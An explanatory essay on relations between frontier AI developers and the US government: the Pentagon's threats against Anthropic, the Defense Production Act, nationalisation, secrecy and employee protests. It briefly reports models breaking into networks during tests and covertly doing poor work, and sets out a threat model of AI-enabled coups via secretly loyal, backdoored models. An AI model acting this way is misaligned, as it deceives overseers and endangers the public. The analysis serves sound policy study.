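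Training a model to rival the leading ones would cost most European countries far too much. They can guard more cheaply against losing access to the best model by keeping a good open-weight model on their own computers and having staff practise with it. Open models have been less than a year behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a country that lost access would fall back by several months rather than lose the capability altogether.

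## What are the dangers of close ties between developers and the state?

Close ties can make it harder for developers and the government to check each other. A company that needs the government's goodwill may keep quiet about its model's flaws, and a government with obedient AI may need fewer people to help it break the law. Some of this is already visible. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel a developer to supply its model on the military's terms, though it never issued the order. The worst danger, that a small group uses AI to seize power, is supported by arguments but not yet by any actual case.

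### Sellers as advisers

Under the 2025 agreements, the companies that sell models to the Pentagon also forecast those models' risks. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", because the companies judge risks to other people's lives. She wants independent assessments, and questioned whether developers whose models had broken into other companies' networks during tests were fit to help design safeguards.

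Developers that sell AI to the state can give officials skewed advice without lying. A developer gains if officials worry about Chinese AI, because that gives them a reason to buy more, and loses if they worry that models invent facts. There are also close personal ties: Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and in June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including current executives of OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it.

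The best reply is that developers know their models better than anyone else does. They also published the most worrying reports of misbehaviour in 2026, including Anthropic's on the break-ins and OpenAI's on models covertly doing poor work, even though neither report was good for sales.

Aviation regulators have also relied on the expertise of the companies they oversee. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress kept the practice but tightened the agency's control over it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House's new AI task force, likes the comparison with aviation, where he says the government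 promoted the industry and safety together. To follow that example, the Pentagon would need enough experts of its own to notice when a supplier is wrong.

Outside testers such as CAISI and Britain's AISI already do some of this, though they depend on developers for access. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to check. Who hires the auditors matters a lot, because an auditor whom the company pays and can replace also has a conflict of interest.

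Khlaaf's criticism doesn't fit Anthropic well. Anthropic told its customer that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it lost the contract because it refused that use. But other developers saw this happen, and those with similar doubts now have a stronger reason not to voice them.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic on 24 February, dates from 1950, when the Korean War was straining American industry. Title I of the act contains two powers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) discusses them separately in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

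The government can require companies to fill its orders first. An AI developer would then have to answer the Pentagon's requests before other customers' when computing capacity is short. Agencies use this power routinely, and Anthropic was not disputing it.

The government can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on conditions the president thinks necessary. It used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used it since, though they redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

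Whether this second power covers Claude depends on what the Pentagon demands:

- **Claude without the contractual limits.** The government could call this the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.
- **A retrained Claude that no longer refuses.** This looks more like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company reject orders for things it doesn't supply. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* adds a technical objection. Safety training shapes the whole model, so removing it produces a different system whose behaviour is hard to predict.

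Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, says in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government had previously used the law to dictate a company's terms of service or to compel a product the company considered unsafe. The Biden administration had invoked the law for AI, but only to make developers report information such as safety test results.

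According to the legal website Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February in favour of the supply-chain-risk designation. But the threat was useful to the administration even without an order, because disobeying an order is a crime and Anthropic would probably have had to comply first and sue afterwards. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat changed the company's behaviour.

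In November, officials may again have considered using the Act, a law about industrial supply, as leverage to influence who runs a company. Nvidia's board was deciding whether to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, discussed forcing Nvidia to shift production to military projects unless Huang came back, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*. A Pentagon official said the conversations never happened, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board saw no threat. The board reinstated Huang after President Trump lobbied it directly.

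Congress could narrow the Defense Production Act. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The government has kept spending under the Act, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported new funds for a gas pipeline in late October. That spending and the power to compel companies come under different parts of the law, so the spending doesn't show whether that power is still in force.

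A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it by 41 votes to 0. The limit is weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies. Elizabeth Warren is about to chair the Senate committee responsible for the Act. She objected to the threat against Anthropic in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*.

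The case for keeping some power to compel is reasonable. If one company had the only model that could find a dangerous flaw in the software that runs power stations, few people would want it to refuse the government access. But in that emergency the government would need priority and speed, which the first power in Title I already provides, and wouldn't need the company to drop a ban on mass surveillance.

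### Should the state own the developers?

Some people think the government should go further and take over the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. A government that owned the developers could end the race between them, pay for better security and stop a profitable but dangerous release. Voters could also remove the people in charge, which they can't do with a chief executive.

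Adam Thierer argues the opposite in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says every major technological revolution leads to calls for central control, always for similar reasons. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but nuclear weapons also led to them, and few people regret that the state took control of those weapons.

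The more serious problem is that a state-owned developer could hardly refuse the state. The government would build the model, test it and use it in war, with no separate company to object. The developer might also lose many of its researchers, who could easily find other work.

Nationalisation doesn't seem close. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that Michael said "I hope not" when asked whether the government should take stakes in AI companies. But Trump told TIME "I might", and pointed to the government's stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that OpenAI had reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent. A stake that small would give the government a financial interest in a company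 whose models it is supposed to test, though not control of the company.

The government can direct developers without owning them. In June, its export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. In October, Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Even a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon has to take that threat seriously.

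### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep ministries running, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops at the National Assembly carried out their orders half-heartedly. The Constitutional Court later cited this as one reason legislators were able to vote martial law down.

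Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that AI could remove this protection. Their analysis, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), describes how it might happen:

1. Armed forces and ministries replace people with AI systems because the systems are faster and cheaper, or because a rival country is doing it.
2. The systems obey whoever is at the top. Alternatively, someone at the developer secretly trains them to be loyal to one person, with a kind of backdoor.
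3. A few people get access to much better models than everyone else, and use them to plan, hack and outmanoeuvre opponents.
4. They give an unlawful order, and nobody in a position to stop it refuses. They may need only a small part of the armed forces if they can confuse or disable the rest.

A coup wouldn't require all of this. AI systems that openly obeyed the president might be enough for one who wanted to stay in office illegally, while a company's executive would have more use for systems that were secretly loyal.

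Replacing officers with copies of one AI model could make an unlawful order more likely to succeed. Suppose the order needs 20 officers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 12 percent. If 20 copies of one model do the same jobs, they will probably all make the same choice, so if the model has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the order has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding. Splitting the jobs among three independent models, each with the same chance of refusing, would cut this to about 73 percent. Real officers influence one another and real models share training data, so neither group is fully independent, but copies of one model are much less independent than either.

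Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and write the same requirements into government contracts. Independent groups should check models for secret loyalties by examining their training data and code as well as the finished system. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Congress and the courts would need their own access to capable models and to people who understand them. Davidson and colleagues also advise against centralising AI development in one project unless other dangers make it necessary, which is another argument against nationalisation.

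The Pentagon now has several AI suppliers, though it chose them for reliability. It is less willing to accept models that refuse orders. To a commander, a trained refusal that would stop a coup looks like a model failing to obey in a crisis. An any-lawful-use clause doesn't require a model to obey unlawful orders, but in a coup, the person who decides what is lawful may be taking part. Limiting such refusals to a few unmistakable cases, such as using force against the legislature, and testing them in exercises could reduce the conflict.

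There is good reason to think a coup by machines isn't imminent. Language models in 2026 sort intelligence and draft plans, but people still occupy buildings, load weapons and repair drones. For the same reason, safeguards would be easiest to introduce now, before anyone depends on the systems.

Human soldiers also refuse orders less reliably than the theory suggests. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, and only a few men refused or tried to stop it. A well-trained model might refuse an order like that every time. So if the model's rules were good and nobody had tampered with them, it isn't clear that replacing soldiers with AI would make atrocities more likely.

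A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders using the fear of a coup as an excuse to install allies over AI companies. The commenter didn't endorse this prediction, but it is a real risk with any oversight that only the executive controls.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that rivals, and eventually open models, will catch up with Claude Mythos. That would make it hard for one group to keep the best models to itself, but it would also let a handful of people disrupt important infrastructure at a critical moment with less expertise than they would need today. Spreading access therefore protects better against a coup by a president or chief executive than against one by a small group of plotters.

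### What secrecy hides and what it protects

Developers have told the public about embarrassing failures in civilian tests. If a model failed the same way on a classified network, the report would probably be classified too, and another developer whose model had the same flaw might never hear of it.

Government secrecy can hide safety problems from the public for decades, as it did with nuclear weapons. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An internal review in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, but the public didn't see the review until 2013.

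Much of the oversight of military AI is already secret. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February agreement before giving the document to The Intercept. The administration also hadn't published its framework for frontier models by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could lose the early access that makes its tests useful.

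Secrecy can also speed up deployment, because fewer people can object. This effect matters more when staff are under orders to deploy new models within 30 days of release.

But developers need help from agencies that work in secret. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's parameters. They thought protecting a model from the most capable states would take years and probably require the national security community's help. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision. They are right that a theft would harm the public as well as the company. An intelligence agency can also warn a company about a foreign spy without revealing how it found out, but only if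 some of the company's staff have clearances.

The government could get most of these benefits and still publish more. It needs to keep the details of a model's defences secret, but it mostly doesn't need to hide how often a military model took an action nobody asked for, or the general type of task involved. An inspector general could publish such a count every year without naming a target or a unit.

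### Employees protest

Employees are among the few people who can see what a developer is doing and object to it. In late February 2026, hundreds of Google employees and a smaller number from OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic's two limits. Google employees then tried to stop their company's deal for classified work.

More than 560 Google employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, on 27 April, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). About two-fifths worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud business. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) later counted more than 600 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. The signatories argued that Google couldn't see or stop harmful uses on a classified network, so it could only guarantee against them by refusing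 all classified work. Information about Claude that later emerged in court largely supports their claim about seeing and stopping harmful uses.

The 2026 letter from Google employees failed, and four days later the Pentagon named Google among the companies that had signed agreements with it. In 2018, more than 4,600 employees had signed the letter against Project Maven, according to The Media Line's *Employees Petition Google CEO To Block Classified Military Use of AI Technology*, and Google had let that contract end. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees then and has roughly 190,000 now, so the share who signed fell from about 5 percent to 0.3 percent. The 2026 letter had much less time to collect names. Google had also spent years rebuilding its defence business, so it had more to lose by giving up the contract than it did in 2018.

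Private persuasion didn't work either. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly opposed mass surveillance and signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also describes messaging Pichai and proposing a framework that nobody evaluated. Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, and that the company then quietly signed.

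More people left in the autumn, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned over Google's military contracts (Sam Biddle, The Intercept, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were preparing to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) says the departures drew attention to how Google oversees this work, but there is no sign that they changed the contract.

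Protest may have had slightly more effect at OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March and said that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Sam Altman admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed", and within days OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Customers and journalists were also complaining, so the change can't be attributed to employees alone.

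The public has doubts about some military AI too. In an Ipsos survey across 28 countries, published in 2021, 61 percent of people opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported them. A group campaigning to ban the weapons commissioned the survey. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more supportive when they read that such weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. People's answers therefore depend a lot on what the question tells them, and both surveys predate the use of frontier models on the battlefield.

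### "Someone else will do it"

Many people who accept military work, including the OpenAI employees who didn't want to give Grok an advantage, argue that if they refused, the work would just go to a less careful supplier.

The argument depends on how likely a replacement is and how much worse it would be. Suppose a careful supplier's model would contribute to 10 serious errors a year and a careless rival's to 14. If the careful supplier refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that the rival takes over and a 10 percent chance that nobody does. Refusing then leads to an average of 12.6 errors a year, compared with 10 from accepting. If the rival's model would contribute to only 11, refusing leads to an average of 9.9, which is slightly better than accepting.

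OpenAI signed an agreement within hours of Anthropic's refusal, and most of the classified work had moved within months. The refusal didn't immediately stop the use of Claude either. Central Command reportedly used it in the Iran war, which began the day after the government's ban.

It is much less clear that Claude's replacements were less careful. Google and xAI loosened the restrictions on their models for the Pentagon's chatbot site, as Albergotti reported, but OpenAI says its agreement has limits much like Anthropic's. Of the documents The Intercept obtained, only OpenAI's have an oversight section, but the government hadn't yet released the other companies' agreements for classified networks. Nobody has published error rates for Claude and the models that replaced it on the same military tasks.

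Anthropic's public refusal may also have improved the terms its rivals got. OpenAI had a strong reason to announce similar limits after Anthropic had drawn public attention to them, and it might not have done so if Anthropic had signed quietly.

The argument is strongest when a supplier can take the job and stay careful. To keep the contract, Anthropic would have had to give up its power to object to the two uses it refused, and it would then have been no more careful about those uses than any other supplier.
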